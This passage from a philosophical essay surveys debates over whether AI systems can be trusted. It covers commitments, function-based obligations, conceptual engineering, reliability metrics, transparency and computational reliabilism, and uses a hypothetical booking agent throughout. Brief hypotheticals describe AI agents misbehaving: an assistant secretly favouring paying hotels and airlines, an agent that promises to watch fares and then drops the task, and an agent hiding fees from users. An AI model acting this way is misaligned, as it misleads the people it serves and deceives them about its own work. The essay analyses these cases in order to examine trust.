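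The objectors can also point to respect, which discretion does not provide. Simpson argues that trusting people shows respect for their ability to choose freely and respond to reasons. If someone asks a passer-by the way to the station, thanks her, and immediately asks the next person the same question, the first may reasonably feel insulted. Nobody insults a route planner by checking its route against another program's, even if the planner weighs tolls, time and fuel. So at least one thing that makes trust between people valuable seems to be missing with machines. However, Simpson also thinks that there are several forms of trust and that it is a mistake to look for a single attitude behind them all. If he is right, premise 1 may be true of the form that expresses respect and false of others.

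### Intentions from the makers, obligations from the function

Other replies dispute premise 2. In *Intentional machines* (2022), Starke and colleagues defend trust in medical AI by appealing to the intentions it has through technology. They also propose that trust in such a system has three aspects: its reliability, competence and intentions.

A program that looks for tumours might be reliable, in that it gives the same answer whenever it sees the same image, and competent, in that its answers are usually right. Its developers may also have set it to raise too many alarms rather than too few, to miss as few tumours as possible. Two hospitals could be equally satisfied with its reliability and competence but disagree about whether to use it because they disagree about that aim.

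The objectors will reply that the aim is the developers' own, just as the affection expressed in a birthday card is the sender's. Starke and colleagues partly accept this. In a passage quoted in *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms at face value*, a study of machine learning in the diagnosis of rare disease, they describe a weaker, indirect sense of trust in AI. It does not require the program to have fully independent agency, because it depends on the intentions of the people who develop the program or check its quality. Hatherley could accept all of this and say that these people are the ones we really trust.

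Makers' intentions also explain less of what a system does as it decides more for itself. A thermostat does exactly what its makers intended when it turns the heating on. The makers of the manager's agent intended it to find a suitable hotel, but none of them intended it to book that particular one, an hour from the station. This reply to premise 2 is therefore weaker for systems that meet the choice condition.

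Simion and Kelp try to base trustworthiness on obligations instead of intentions. They first try to extend Hawley's account to machines by treating a cancer-detecting program as "committed" to whatever its design requires. But if a design flaw leaves the program unable to recognise the simplest tumours, it still works exactly as designed, so it meets all its commitments and counts as just as trustworthy as a good program. Hawley can say that a person who takes on a role, such as doctor, also takes on its commitments. This is harder to say of a program, because particular programs have designs but the general kind "cancer-detecting AI" does not.

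Hawley's account also implies, oddly, that a machine can be trustworthy by committing to nothing. For her, being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, and a cautious person can do this partly by making few of them. Simion and Kelp imagine a self-driving car that never commits to driving anyone anywhere. It has no unfulfilled commitments, but it is surely less trustworthy than a car that accepts passengers and occasionally fails them.

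They propose instead that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. A design function is what the designer intended the thing to do. An etiological function is something beneficial that things of a kind have done and that helps to explain why such things still exist. A heart has the etiological function of pumping blood, while a knife has both kinds of function, because people designed it to cut and have kept making knives because they cut well. When the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. The flawed program is therefore less trustworthy than a normal one, because recognising tumours is part of why people keep making such programs.

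On this account, trustworthiness comes in degrees. A system is maximally trustworthy for a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its function-based obligations to perform that task. How close it must come to this maximum to count as trustworthy outright depends on the context. The account also gives a reason to include or omit items on checklists such as the European Guidelines. Simion and Kelp suggest that a credit-scoring program has an obligation to be explainable, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A diagnostic program may have no such obligation to patients, since most would understand little of the explanation.

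The objectors' best answer concerns the word "obligation". Simion and Kelp apply the same kind of functional norm to hearts and washing machines. A heart that beats irregularly is not working as it should, but we can't blame it, and it has not wronged its owner. Hatherley denied that AI can bear obligations in the sense that makes a trustee blameworthy, and being subject to functional norms does not show that it can. Simion and Kelp can reply that trustworthiness never required blame, but that returns the dispute to premise 1.

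The function-based account also gives little support to the choice condition. A thermostat has the function of keeping a house warm, so on this account it is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to do so, even though it decides nothing. If this makes it apt to speak of trusting the thermostat, the "only when" claim is false. Systems that choose may even be harder to assess, because their functions can be unclear. People might keep making a program that recommends videos because it holds viewers' attention, which benefits the company that runs it. If holding attention is its function, the program could be very trustworthy at that and not at all trustworthy at recommending videos worth seeing. A viewer told only that it is "trustworthy" would not know which was meant.

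### When a language model promises

Agents built on language models accept tasks in the words people use to make commitments. Suppose the manager's agent tells her it will watch the train fares until Friday and rebook if they fall. On Hawley's account, she trusts the agent if the message creates a commitment and she relies on the agent to meet it, whatever its motives.

Suppose the agent stops running that night and nothing checks the fares. A human assistant who had said the same thing and then forgotten would owe the manager an explanation, and might be ashamed or take more care next time. The agent can also produce an apology. But if it keeps no record of the conversation, the failure may not affect what it does afterwards. Even if it keeps one, it may not do any better until its developers change the system.

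*When the Algorithm Speaks First* holds that betrayal is possible only if someone made a commitment and could have kept it. The manager's agent may well have been able to watch the fares, but it is less clear whether it committed to doing so. It did if saying "I will" in the right setting is enough. But committing may also require understanding that one will have to answer for the commitment. In that case, Braun and Albrecht's view that current AI agents have no standpoint from which to justify what they do is a reason to think that the agent made no commitment.

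Hawley's claim that a trustworthy person avoids commitments she is not competent to keep is useful whichever view is right. Developers could test an agent for something similar by recording how often it does what it says it will do. An agent that readily agrees to things it cannot do would score badly, and users would have good reason not to rely on what it agrees to, even if it cannot, strictly speaking, make commitments.

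Goodwill is harder to test for. Ryan restricts his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, and an agent that both books hotels and writes software does not fit that description well. But his claim that AI feels nothing does not depend on how many tasks it can do. Someone who accepts Dennett's intentional stance may say that an agent has something like goodwill if that is the best way to predict how it treats its users. Ryan would still ask whether the agent feels anything. Its own statements are poor evidence of feeling, because language models learn from text in which people express concern for one another and could reproduce those expressions without feeling any concern.

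Another possibility is that the message about the fares commits the company that provides the agent, as a clerk's signature can commit a bank. The manager would then be able to complain to the company, though not to the agent, if nothing had checked the fares by Friday.

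## Two ways round the objection: widen the concept, or trust the people behind the system

Someone who accepts that machines have neither motives nor obligations can still speak of trust in AI in two ways. They can give "trust" a different meaning for machines, or they can keep the ordinary meaning and say that they trust the people behind the machine, such as the company that sold the manager her agent.

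Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) widened the concept in *Trust does not need to be human*, a reply to Hatherley. They argued that we can discuss trust in medical AI if we do not simply assume that trust describes relations between humans. A critic will answer that trust describes such relations by definition. We then need a reason to prefer one meaning to another.

### Choosing a concept of trust

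Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, looks for such a reason by treating the question as one of conceptual engineering. Conceptual engineers ask which concepts people should use, as well as which ones they use now. In 2006, for example, astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto, because that definition fitted their best theories of how planets form. On this approach, critics have to show that people would be better off with a concept of trust that excludes machines, not just that trusting a machine sounds wrong.

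Viehoff proposes four desiderata, or things that a good concept of trust should do:

- distinguish trust from mere reliance
- explain how trust can be rational and how it helps people to cooperate
- account for the feelings that follow when trust fails
- explain distrust, and how it differs from merely not trusting

Viehoff then compares narrow accounts, on which only agents with advanced capacities can be trustees, with wide ones such as Nguyen's. The wide accounts seem to fail the first test. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped wondering whether he would appear, but Baier's example is supposed to show that they did not trust him. Viehoff replies that the wide accounts draw a different distinction, between relying on something while monitoring it and relying on it without thinking about it. People need that distinction too, because they have to decide what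 they can safely stop monitoring.

The second test also favors neither kind of account. Narrow accounts explain cooperation well, since people often make an effort when they know that someone is counting on them. But cooperation also requires people to stop checking on one another, and wide accounts explain that, along with much of how people use tools.

Viehoff points out that broken trust does not always feel like betrayal, although betrayal ought to favour the narrow accounts. A lecturer who trusted a student to attend an online appointment is only slightly annoyed when he misses it. On this view, failures of trust all involve an unpleasant surprise, and so does the failure of a violinist's bow during a concert. This is the least convincing of the four comparisons, because the burglar Stan would be unpleasantly surprised to find Jane at home with a cold, yet few people would say that she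 had broken his trust.

Hawley explains distrust in terms of commitments, and the narrow accounts can use that explanation. On the wide accounts, distrust is a settled tendency to keep questioning whether something will work, so a passenger can distrust an old lift and still take it, listening to every noise.

Viehoff concludes that neither kind of account is clearly better, as long as everyone knows which concept they are using. This is awkward for the choice condition, because neither concept starts to apply when a machine starts making choices. The narrow accounts exclude the thermostat and, if the critics are right about motives, the manager's agent too, while the wide accounts include both. A machine's discretion matters most on a middle position like Nickel's, which extends trust to machines but keeps the idea that a trustee ought to do its job. Viehoff has some sympathy for such a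 position.

### A separate notion for machines

Zanotti and colleagues avoid the choice by keeping two notions of trust, one for people and one for AI. They begin with the purpose of the notion of trustworthy AI. Only one of the seven requirements in the European Guidelines, technical robustness and safety, is mainly about how well a system performs. The others cover matters such as privacy, fairness and human oversight. Zanotti and colleagues infer that the notion is useful because it includes the value judgements people make in designing and using a system. For example, developers make such a judgement when they choose the categories into which a program sorts people, or when they accept less accuracy to make the program understandable to users.

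On this proposal, trusting a person and trusting an AI system both require reliability and something more. Between people, the further requirement may be goodwill or obligation, while for AI it is a set of features such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy. If the proposal is right, the category-mistake objection fails, because its first premise, that only something with motives or obligations can be trustworthy, is true only of trust between people.

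Zanotti and colleagues argue that the word "trust" fits both cases because both kinds of trust give a vulnerable person some guarantee beyond a good record. They imagine climbing a rickety ladder while a colleague, Jessie, holds it. Jessie might get distracted or even let go on purpose, but is morally obliged not to, which gives the climber some protection. With AI, the protection comes from the values and ethical constraints that people have built into the system. The comparison is rather loose, because Jessie can act on the obligation while holding the ladder, whereas a program's fairness protects a user only if somebody has tested for it and keeps checking. This raises the question of whether the user is trusting the program or the people who check it.

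If we can define a notion of trust specifically for AI, a critic may ask why we can't define one for lifts and thermostats. Zanotti and colleagues answer that AI systems perform tasks that greatly affect people's lives, work largely without human guidance, and often do so in ways that nobody can follow or has explicitly laid down. Trust matters where the trustee's behaviour is uncertain. This reasoning is close to the idea behind the choice condition, but their examples don't meet that condition. One is a program that distinguishes cancerous skin lesions from harmless ones, and another is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Both make predictions and leave the action to somebody else.

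Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *Two Dogmas of Trustworthy AI*, trace the objection to two unwarranted assumptions. The first concerns how trustworthy AI is related to trust between people, and the second is that people who speak of trust in AI mean it literally. Giving up either assumption answers the objection. We give up the first if we keep two notions of trust. If we give up the second, "trust" becomes a metaphor like "virus", which is a good word for a program that copies itself and spreads even though nobody thinks the program is alive.

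On this reading, the choice condition is a claim about when the metaphor works, and it becomes fairly plausible. Trusting a human assistant is more like letting an agent choose a hotel than like setting a thermostat. But a metaphor can work better or worse, so this reading gives no reason to think it is appropriate to speak of trust *only* when the machine decides.

Donati's view suggests that we could keep the boundary but stop using the word "trust", since something other than trust could begin when a machine decides.

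### Trust as an amount

In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (*Minds and Machines*, 2025), Ferrario treats reliance as the basic relation and trust as a quantity that every case of reliance has, much as every journey has a speed, rather than as reliance plus an extra factor. The amount of trust falls as the trustor devotes more resources to monitoring. It rises with what she expects to gain, which depends partly on how confident she is that the system will succeed.

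Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses a program to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob and his colleagues follow the program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But Bob also studies the program's documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions, and has had an engineer build an interface to its technical details. He reaches the same results as his colleagues with much more effort, so he trusts the program less. Even if the hospital required everyone to make certain checks, Bob's trust could still grow as he became more confident.

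On this account, a doctor who never checks anything because he is lazy has a high level of trust, which may sound like undeserved praise. Ferrario therefore adds that good reliance must be appropriate, meaning the user follows the system when it is right and not when it is wrong, and calibrated, meaning it results from what the system can do. A system is trustworthy if its capabilities give people reasons to rely on it with a high level of trust.

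If trust is a quantity of this kind, we no longer need to ask whether we can properly speak of trusting a thermostat. Most households trust theirs a great deal, and the manager probably trusts her agent less, because she checks its bookings. The "only when" claim is then false. This approach is practical because researchers can measure monitoring, and "trust it less" becomes clear advice to check more. But it doesn't address betrayal, and Ferrario expects some scholars to keep modelling trust in AI on trust between people. Nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

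### What widening the concept might cost

Many critics worry less about the logic of the wider concepts than about the effects of adopting them. One fear is that users will think machines have feelings. Freiman (2022) notes in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’* that people who treat robots or voice assistants as human-like often give them some moral status as well. Someone who hears that her assistant is trustworthy may conclude that it cares what happens to her.

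Pepijn Al, who wrote the Justice Everywhere post on trust and responsiveness, thinks that trust has a function that is absent between people and AI. According to Viehoff, Al also warns that the language of trust may give the false impression that developers share responsibility with their systems, or have none when the systems fail.

There is also the charge of ethics-washing, which means using ethical language to deflect criticism and delay regulation without behaving any better. Metzinger called the story of trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry". He and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the European expert group, later wrote that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf". But Freiman separates criticism of this story from criticism of the concept, and the charge applies mainly to the story. Although "trustworthy" probably sells better, a company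 could use "reliable AI" for the same purpose.

In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues object to efforts by public bodies and technology companies to repair what those organisations see as a lack of public trust in medical AI. The paper argues that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the public's relationship with this technology, and at worst an inappropriate one.

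Viehoff thinks the fears about feelings and blame arise from a mismatch between how people use the word "trust" and what they take it to mean, and borrows an example from the philosopher Sally Haslanger. Teachers at a school would probably define "parent" as a child's biological mother or father, but in practice they use the word for whoever mainly looks after the child. People might likewise apply "trust" to machines in a wide sense but still draw conclusions that hold only in the narrow one. The critics want to persuade people to stop applying the word to machines, but changing what people take it to mean would also remove the mismatch. Viehoff also doubts that the confusion is common. In one study, people who thought they could assess AI for trustworthiness were no more likely than others to hold it fully morally responsible. This is only partly reassuring, because Al was also worried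 about *shared* responsibility, which that finding does not address.

Viehoff's more original reply is that a narrow concept of trust also leaves people unable to distrust machines. If machines can't be untrustworthy, a wary user can only decline to rely on them, and often she doesn't have that option. Large companies build many of the systems that people more or less have to use, and their aims may conflict with those of their users. Viehoff is inclined to think that being able to distrust such systems is worth the risk of trusting them too easily. Openly distrusting a system may also lead its designers to improve it, much as the shopkeeper hoped that trusting the man on the till would help him become trustworthy. Viehoff admits that this is partly a question about how people will use the words.

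The critics can fairly reply that if the problem is that a company's aims conflict with its users', the company deserves the distrust, and the narrow concept already allows us to distrust companies.

### Speaking of reliability instead

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, propose that developers should aim for reliable AI rather than morally trustworthy AI. On their view, to trust someone is to expect her to do the right thing for the right reasons. A trustworthy data scientist, for example, makes sure that her data represent the whole population because she wants to avoid bias. AI cannot recognise a reason as a right one, so they think that it cannot be trustworthy and that encouraging trust in it is unethical. They also think encouraging trust is unnecessary, because users can protect themselves well enough if they know how reliable a system is.

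In their sense, an agent is reliable at a task if it tends to succeed and would also succeed in other relevant situations. One of their examples is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It combines hundreds of pieces of data into a score that predicts how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the case in the long term. Staff came to see the tool as unreliable because its score seemed to change at random when they ran it several times on what looked like the same information.

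Dorsch and Deroy want such systems to tell users how reliable they are, for instance by giving an F1 score. Suppose a program examines 1,000 X-rays, of which 60 show a tumour. It flags 50 images, and 40 of those really do show one. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 40/50 = 0.80. Its recall, the share of tumours that it finds, is 40/60, or about 0.67. The F1 score combines the two:

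F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.73

Dorsch and Deroy cite recent experiments which suggest that scores like this help people to judge how far to rely on a system.

To calculate the score, somebody has to know which images really show tumours. Dorsch and Deroy therefore limit their claim to systems that support human decisions and that developers have trained on data with known right answers. The developers of the agent that booked the family's train could report how often its passengers arrive on time. But if the family had not decided how much punctuality mattered, there is no right answer for scoring that part of the choice. Reliability in this sense therefore does not apply when a system decides something its user left open. That is a good reason to treat such systems differently, but it does not show that trust should replace reliability in those cases.

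Zanotti and colleagues also argue that reliability is not enough, citing some programs for detecting skin cancer that perform well in tests but significantly worse on dark skin. This example supports their case less than they suppose, because a program that fails on dark skin fails in plenty of relevant situations and so is not reliable in Dorsch and Deroy's sense. Transparency is a better example, because a program could find nearly every cancer in patients of all kinds and a doctor might still have no idea why it gave a particular diagnosis.

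Zanotti and colleagues argue against expanding "reliability" to cover transparency and the other ethical requirements. They say we would then need a way to distinguish expanded reliability from the ordinary kind, and that reliance does not capture the trustor's vulnerability. They also fear that people would come to see ethics as a matter of technical design, for which only the designers were responsible. But their own notion of trust in AI faces the same danger, since it also includes features that engineers build in. Vulnerability is not unique to trust either, since someone who relies on a seat belt in a crash is also vulnerable.

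Freiman expects people to keep saying "trustworthy AI" whatever philosophers recommend. He would rather scholars study how trust comes about in a democracy and what people's distrust reveals about who has power over them.

### Trusting the people behind the system

The other way round the objection keeps the concept of trust as it is but changes who is trusted. On this view, a pedestrian who trusts a bridge not to collapse is really trusting the people who built it and those who maintain it. Freiman distinguishes a strong version, in which we trust only people and institutions, from a weaker one, in which we do trust the bridge but find on closer examination that we trust the people as well. According to Freiman, Sutrop allows talk of trust in AI only when the AI is human-like or when we mean the individuals and institutions behind it.

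The bridge is an easy case because its builders settled nearly everything about it that matters to the pedestrian. AI agents are harder because, by premise 3 of the argument about deciding, some things are left for them to decide, and their developers did not settle those things. Nobody at the company chose the hotel an hour from the station. If trusting people means leaving something for them to settle, as premise 1 requires, the manager did not trust the developers with the choice of hotel.

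She did leave them to decide how to train the agent, which tests it had to pass, and whether it must ask before making a booking it can't cancel. She can trust them to build an agent that books well, which is a different task from booking well. Similarly, when a head teacher appoints a new member of staff, parents trust her to have picked someone who will handle a crying child properly, even though she won't be in the classroom to decide what he says.

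Premise 3 therefore does not rule out trust in the developers, but that trust does not cover everything the manager depends on the agent for. Suppose the developers test the agent thoroughly, fix the faults they find and warn customers about the rest. If the agent then makes a bad booking, they have not let her down, even though the task she left to it has gone badly. If they instead skipped the tests, they have let her down, even if by luck the agent has made only good bookings for a year.

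The parents can trust both the new teacher and the head. Someone who accepts the strong version has to say that the manager trusts the developers and only relies on the agent. That position is consistent, but it makes the "whenever" claim false, because on that view an agent's decisions never turn reliance on it into trust.

Viehoff uses a related point against Nickel, who says that we trust the program but blame its makers. Viehoff argues that if someone feels betrayed by the engineer who designed her phone, then it was the engineer she trusted. The case of the careful developers gives Nickel a partial answer. The manager can think the agent ought to have booked a better hotel without thinking anyone is to blame, so her expectation of the agent is not just another way of stating what she expects of its makers.

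It is easier to hold developers accountable for an agent's choices than to say that the manager trusted them with those choices. Joanna Bryson, whose work Freiman discusses, points out that institutions are also complex and autonomous, yet we hold them to account. Many organisations keep records of who did what and why, and software companies could do the same. Bryson thinks that trust is possible only between peers. If we can trace accountability to people, she argues, we have no reason to trust AI.

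The manager may also find it hard to say who "the developers" are. One company may have trained the language model and another built the booking service on top of it, while her own employer decided how much the agent could spend. In work that Freiman describes, Gernot Rieder, Judith Simon and Pak-Hang Wong look beyond any single company. They would ask those who offer a system to disclose its goals and their financial interests in it, and to take account of the values of the people who trust it, above all the most vulnerable. They doubt that a label or a technical standard could ensure that this happens, and conclude that trust should ultimately extend only to the democratic and political culture around AI products.

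### A rival condition

Purves, Sturm and Madock, in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)* (2024 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society), also look beyond the machine and treat AI as a complex system spread across an institution. They want an account of trustworthiness that neither restricts it to full moral agents nor extends it to mere tools. The condition they propose is quite different from the choice condition. They argue that only AI that informs decisions about "qualification problems" can count as trustworthy or untrustworthy. In a qualification problem, someone must decide whether a person qualifies for some beneficial or harmful treatment, such as a loan or a prison sentence.

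On their account, a system of this kind is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts of the situation, and gives the public evidence of both. They model this on trust in institutions.

The two conditions give different results for the Allegheny tool. Deciding whether to investigate a family is a qualification problem, so Purves and colleagues can call the tool trustworthy or untrustworthy. The choice condition rules this out, because the tool estimates a probability and does not decide what to do. If the score reaches a threshold, an investigation is mandatory, but the tool did not make that rule. Below the threshold, a staff member decides.

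The rival condition gives the more natural answer here. A family investigated because of a faulty score could well call the tool untrustworthy, and it would be odd to tell them that the word does not apply because the tool had not chosen anything. The institutional model also explains why the office using the tool matters. Parents in custody battles sometimes report each other repeatedly. Dorsch and Deroy mention that staff take the motives behind such reports into account, while the tool has no information about them. An office that lets its staff do this may respond to the morally important facts even though the score does not. The same score would deserve less trust in an office where staff always had to follow it.

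But the rival condition excludes many AI systems. Under it, the manager's agent can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, however much it decides for itself, because booking a hotel is not a qualification problem. The same is true of a self-driving car carrying a family. Purves and colleagues may have singled out qualification problems because the person being assessed has a claim to fair treatment, which gives a system moral facts to respond to. But passengers also have claims, at least to a safe journey.

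The two conditions also concern different people. The choice condition is about someone who gives a system a goal and lets it choose how to get there, as the manager does. In the Allegheny case, the families have the most reason to care whether the tool is trustworthy, but they gave it no goal and may never have heard of it. If it is apt for them to distrust the tool, then people can aptly distrust a system to which they have delegated nothing.

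## When trust in a system that chooses its own actions is justified

Even if one of these replies works and people can aptly speak of trusting an AI agent, they still need evidence about the particular agent, and what evidence they need depends on how much they leave to it. In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (2021), von Eschenbach gives the example of a broker who invests a client's money. The client has good reason to think she can earn him a reasonable return. She knows he is strongly committed to fighting climate change, but she puts his money into fossil fuel companies and earns the return he hoped for. Von Eschenbach thinks the client could still be justified in feeling betrayed.

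The client would not have discovered the problem by checking his returns, because they were exactly what the broker had promised. If he had told her which shares to buy, he would only have needed to know whether she carried out orders, but he left the choice to her, so he also needs to know how she chooses. Von Eschenbach concludes that trust is fitting only if the trustor has good reason to believe that the trustee is competent and will act on the trustor's behalf, which includes not acting against the trustor's values.

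The broker's motives are worth knowing too, even on Coleman's rule, because they affect what she is likely to do next. One broker might buy oil shares because she misjudged how strongly her client felt, and another because the oil company paid her a commission. The first will probably stop once her client complains, but the second may look for another commission.

The client could forbid fossil fuel investments in writing, and then forbid tobacco too if he found he owned shares in a tobacco company. But he is unlikely to think of everything he would object to, so he will depend on the broker's judgement however long the list gets.

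### Competence and alignment

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) set out similar requirements for AI. They argue that users trust both the assistant and its developer, and that each must be competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned with the user's values and interests. Trust can therefore go wrong in four ways, since either the assistant or the developer may lack either property.

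An assistant may lack competence at just one step of a long plan. If a task has 20 steps and the assistant gets each right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the whole task correctly only about 82% of the time. An assistant may also be misaligned by accident. Manzini and colleagues imagine a medical assistant trained on an internet forum where non-experts discuss their illnesses. Its advice might sound convincing but be unsafe.

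A developer lacks competence if it can't show that its product is safe, or has never found out what users need. A developer can also be competent but misaligned. In another of their examples, a user thinks of his assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit him, but its developer has designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for this treatment. This case is most like the broker's, because the user may have a pleasant holiday and never suspect anything.

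Manzini and colleagues say that a trustworthy assistant requires a competent and well-motivated developer. This seems slightly too strong, since a careless developer could produce a good assistant by luck. The developer's qualities matter to the user mainly as evidence of how good the assistant is likely to be. A user who knew the developer was careless would have little reason to expect the next version to be as good.

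They also distinguish well-grounded trust from trust that the evidence supports, though they call both "justified". They say the trustee's actual trustworthiness ultimately matters, but people must act on the evidence they have. In the sense they adopt, good evidence permits trust without requiring it. The office manager could have excellent evidence about her agent and still reasonably prefer to book the hotel herself.

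Her own impression of the agent is poor evidence. Manzini and colleagues cite research suggesting that people tend to trust machines more when the machines behave like humans, and that such behaviour may even make up for low reliability. People also form emotional bonds with systems they know are machines. A developer who wanted users to trust a bad assistant could exploit both tendencies.

So Manzini and colleagues look for evidence in three other places, starting with the assistant's design. Developers should test the assistant throughout development, monitor it after release, and study how people use it, since some features may lead users to expect too much. But developers cannot foresee every use, and testing an assistant on its own would not reveal problems that arise when it interacts with other assistants. For example, if two assistants try to book the same concert tickets for different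 users, one may force the other to accept a worse option by committing first.

Evidence can also come from the developer, which can publish claims precise enough to be proved false and have a team independent of the builders test the product. However, companies also have commercial aims and may have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. Manzini and colleagues therefore add outside governance, in which auditors, regulators and professional bodies check the developer and give users a way to seek redress. Manzini and colleagues all worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, so their readers have some reason to want outsiders to check developers' claims, as the paper recommends.

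The company that trained a model can't anticipate every product that other companies will build on it, and the companies that build those products may not have access to the model.

Asking for evidence to justify trust creates a tension, because the more evidence people have, the less they need to trust. Manzini and colleagues accept that good documentation can largely replace direct trust in developers. But they think some uncertainty will always remain with systems that act autonomously, so documents can signal trustworthiness but not fully prove it. On this view, good evidence makes it reasonable for the manager to stop checking every booking, although checking might still uncover a fault.

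They leave open how much testing is enough and whose values an assistant should serve. The second question is hard because a swindler's assistant could be highly competent and perfectly aligned with him, which would give him good reason to trust it and his victims good reason not to.

### Good reasons and lucky ones

Trust in a trustworthy system can still be unjustified, as when the hospital bought an excellent program based on a brochure. A manager who chose an excellent agent for its cheerful tone would get a good hotel, but she would also have trusted a bad agent with the same tone. If she keeps choosing agents this way, she will probably end up with a bad one.

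Distrust can be lucky or unlucky in the same way. Whether someone trusts or distrusts an agent, whether it deserves trust, and whether her reasons are good are three separate matters, so there are eight possible cases:

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| She trusts a trustworthy agent | Independent tests covered tasks like hers | She likes its tone |
| She trusts an untrustworthy agent | A normally careful auditor missed a fault | An advertisement won her over |
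| She distrusts a trustworthy agent | Its maker earns commission from some hotels, though this has not affected its choices | She dislikes the founder's accent |
| She distrusts an untrustworthy agent | Its records show that it hid fees from other users | She thinks its logo is unlucky |

If justification depends only on the evidence, her attitude is justified in every case in the "good reasons" column. If her attitude must also fit the facts, it is justified in only two of the eight cases: when she has good reasons to trust an agent that is trustworthy, and when she has good reasons to distrust one that is not.

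*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of justified distrust that no test of the system would remove. A health insurer uses a program to estimate people's risk of future illness, then uses the estimates to raise premiums or refuse coverage. Independent agencies have certified that the program meets all kinds of requirements. A customer may still be justified in distrusting it, because the insurer can make money by overestimating risks, even if it does not do so. The certificates do not address this worry, which is about the people using the program.

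Paaßen and colleagues also point out that someone can trust a system with the tasks its developers trained it for and distrust it with other tasks. An accurate explanation of how the system works might strengthen both the trust and the distrust, since it could show what the system does well and where it is likely to fail.

### Looking inside and looking at the record

Von Eschenbach argues that trust in AI requires transparency because a trustor needs to know how and why the trustee acts. That is difficult to know with neural networks. Deep Patient, a neural network trained on the medical records of 700,000 patients, predicted several diseases better than simpler programs did, but its developers did not know how it reached its predictions. On von Eschenbach's view, we might judge such a system reliable, but it would not be fitting to trust it.

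He does not require a complete account of the network. Patients can trust a doctor without understanding the biology behind her advice, as long as they can see that the advice is competent and in their interests. Likewise, users of AI need to know why it made a particular decision, which a list of everything that happened inside the network would not tell them.

Durán and Pozzi describe a method that comes close to providing such explanations by measuring how much each piece of information about a person affects a program's output. In one example, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had made 14,000 dollars in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above 10,000 dollars report low incomes. The method attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education rather than to his origin, which one might have suspected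 was the reason.

But we may have no better reason to believe the explanation than to believe the program. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that such explanations usually come from a second algorithm, which may be just as opaque. It could leave out important variables or group cases in a biased way. If we need a third algorithm to explain the second, we will need another to explain that one, and so on.

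This objection shows that an explanation can be inaccurate, but explanations are still useful because we can test them. If the program relied on the man's marital status, changing only that entry should often change the result. Someone could run this test on thousands of people without seeing inside either algorithm. The explanations would then have a track record, and if it was good, we could rely on them for the same reason we rely on other things with good records.

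Durán and Pozzi add that knowing how a program reached a result does not make the result right. They discuss a neural network that classified photographs of people as "criminal" or "non-criminal" from features such as the curve of the mouth, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. Knowing that it used such features does not help a judge understand what causes crime, but it does give the judge an excellent reason not to use the program, one that the accuracy figure does not reveal. The example therefore supports transparency at least as much as it undermines it.

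The main alternative is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek developed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust* (2019). It says that people can justifiably believe a computer's results if the process that produces them is reliable, even if nobody can follow the process. Transparency looks for justification inside the algorithm. As Durán (2026) explains in *Beyond Transparency*, computational reliabilism looks for it outside. Durán and Formanek identify four kinds of evidence:

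- verification and validation, which check that the program calculates what its designers intended and that its results fit the world
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results hold up when the inputs or assumptions change a little
- the history of earlier successes and failures
- expert knowledge

Durán and Jongsma extended the approach to medical AI. In a later version, Durán and Pozzi also count scientific debate about a program's results. For example, the BenevolentAI system identified the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using the system then advised caution for those patients. The debate improved the recommendation without anyone examining how the algorithm worked.

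Durán and Pozzi admit that users seldom have every relevant kind of evidence, so users may give too much weight to the few kinds they have. They call this "the tyranny of the few". A manager faces this risk if all she knows about her agent is that the hotels it chooses get good ratings.

Applying the approach to agents that act raises a bigger difficulty. Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable algorithm can justify a doctor's belief in its results but does not by itself justify acting on them. A program might correctly predict that an operation would lengthen a patient's life by a few months, and the patient might still prefer to spend the time at home. The doctor therefore has to consider the result before deciding what to do. The manager's agent acts on its predictions without a person considering them first. When it books a hotel, it makes the decision that Durán and Jongsma leave to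 human deliberation, and evidence that its predictions are accurate does not by itself justify that decision.

Philosophers disagree about whether opacity rules out trust. In *AI, Trust and Reliability*, Robertson (2025) reports that Baron thinks people can appropriately trust AI they cannot explain if they have sound inductive evidence about it, while Fan thinks opacity disqualifies AI from being trusted. Robertson argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows. Mitchell also argues that opacity should not entirely prevent trust, but leaves other objections to trusting AI unanswered.

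The broker example suggests a reason to side at least partly with Baron. Her client can discover the fossil fuel companies by reading a list of the shares she bought, without seeing inside her head. Similarly, a complete log of an agent's messages, searches and payments would show how it completed a task, even if nobody understood the network that produced them. Von Eschenbach is right that the means matter, but we may be able to learn about them without explaining the algorithm.

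A log is much weaker evidence of why an agent acted than of what it did, so it is also weaker evidence of what the agent will do in a new situation. Explanations could help, though von Eschenbach doubts that most users could interpret them. Users would have to rely on experts who can. He therefore recommends asking whether we can trust the whole system of people, organisations and machines in which the AI operates.

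### What a clean record proves

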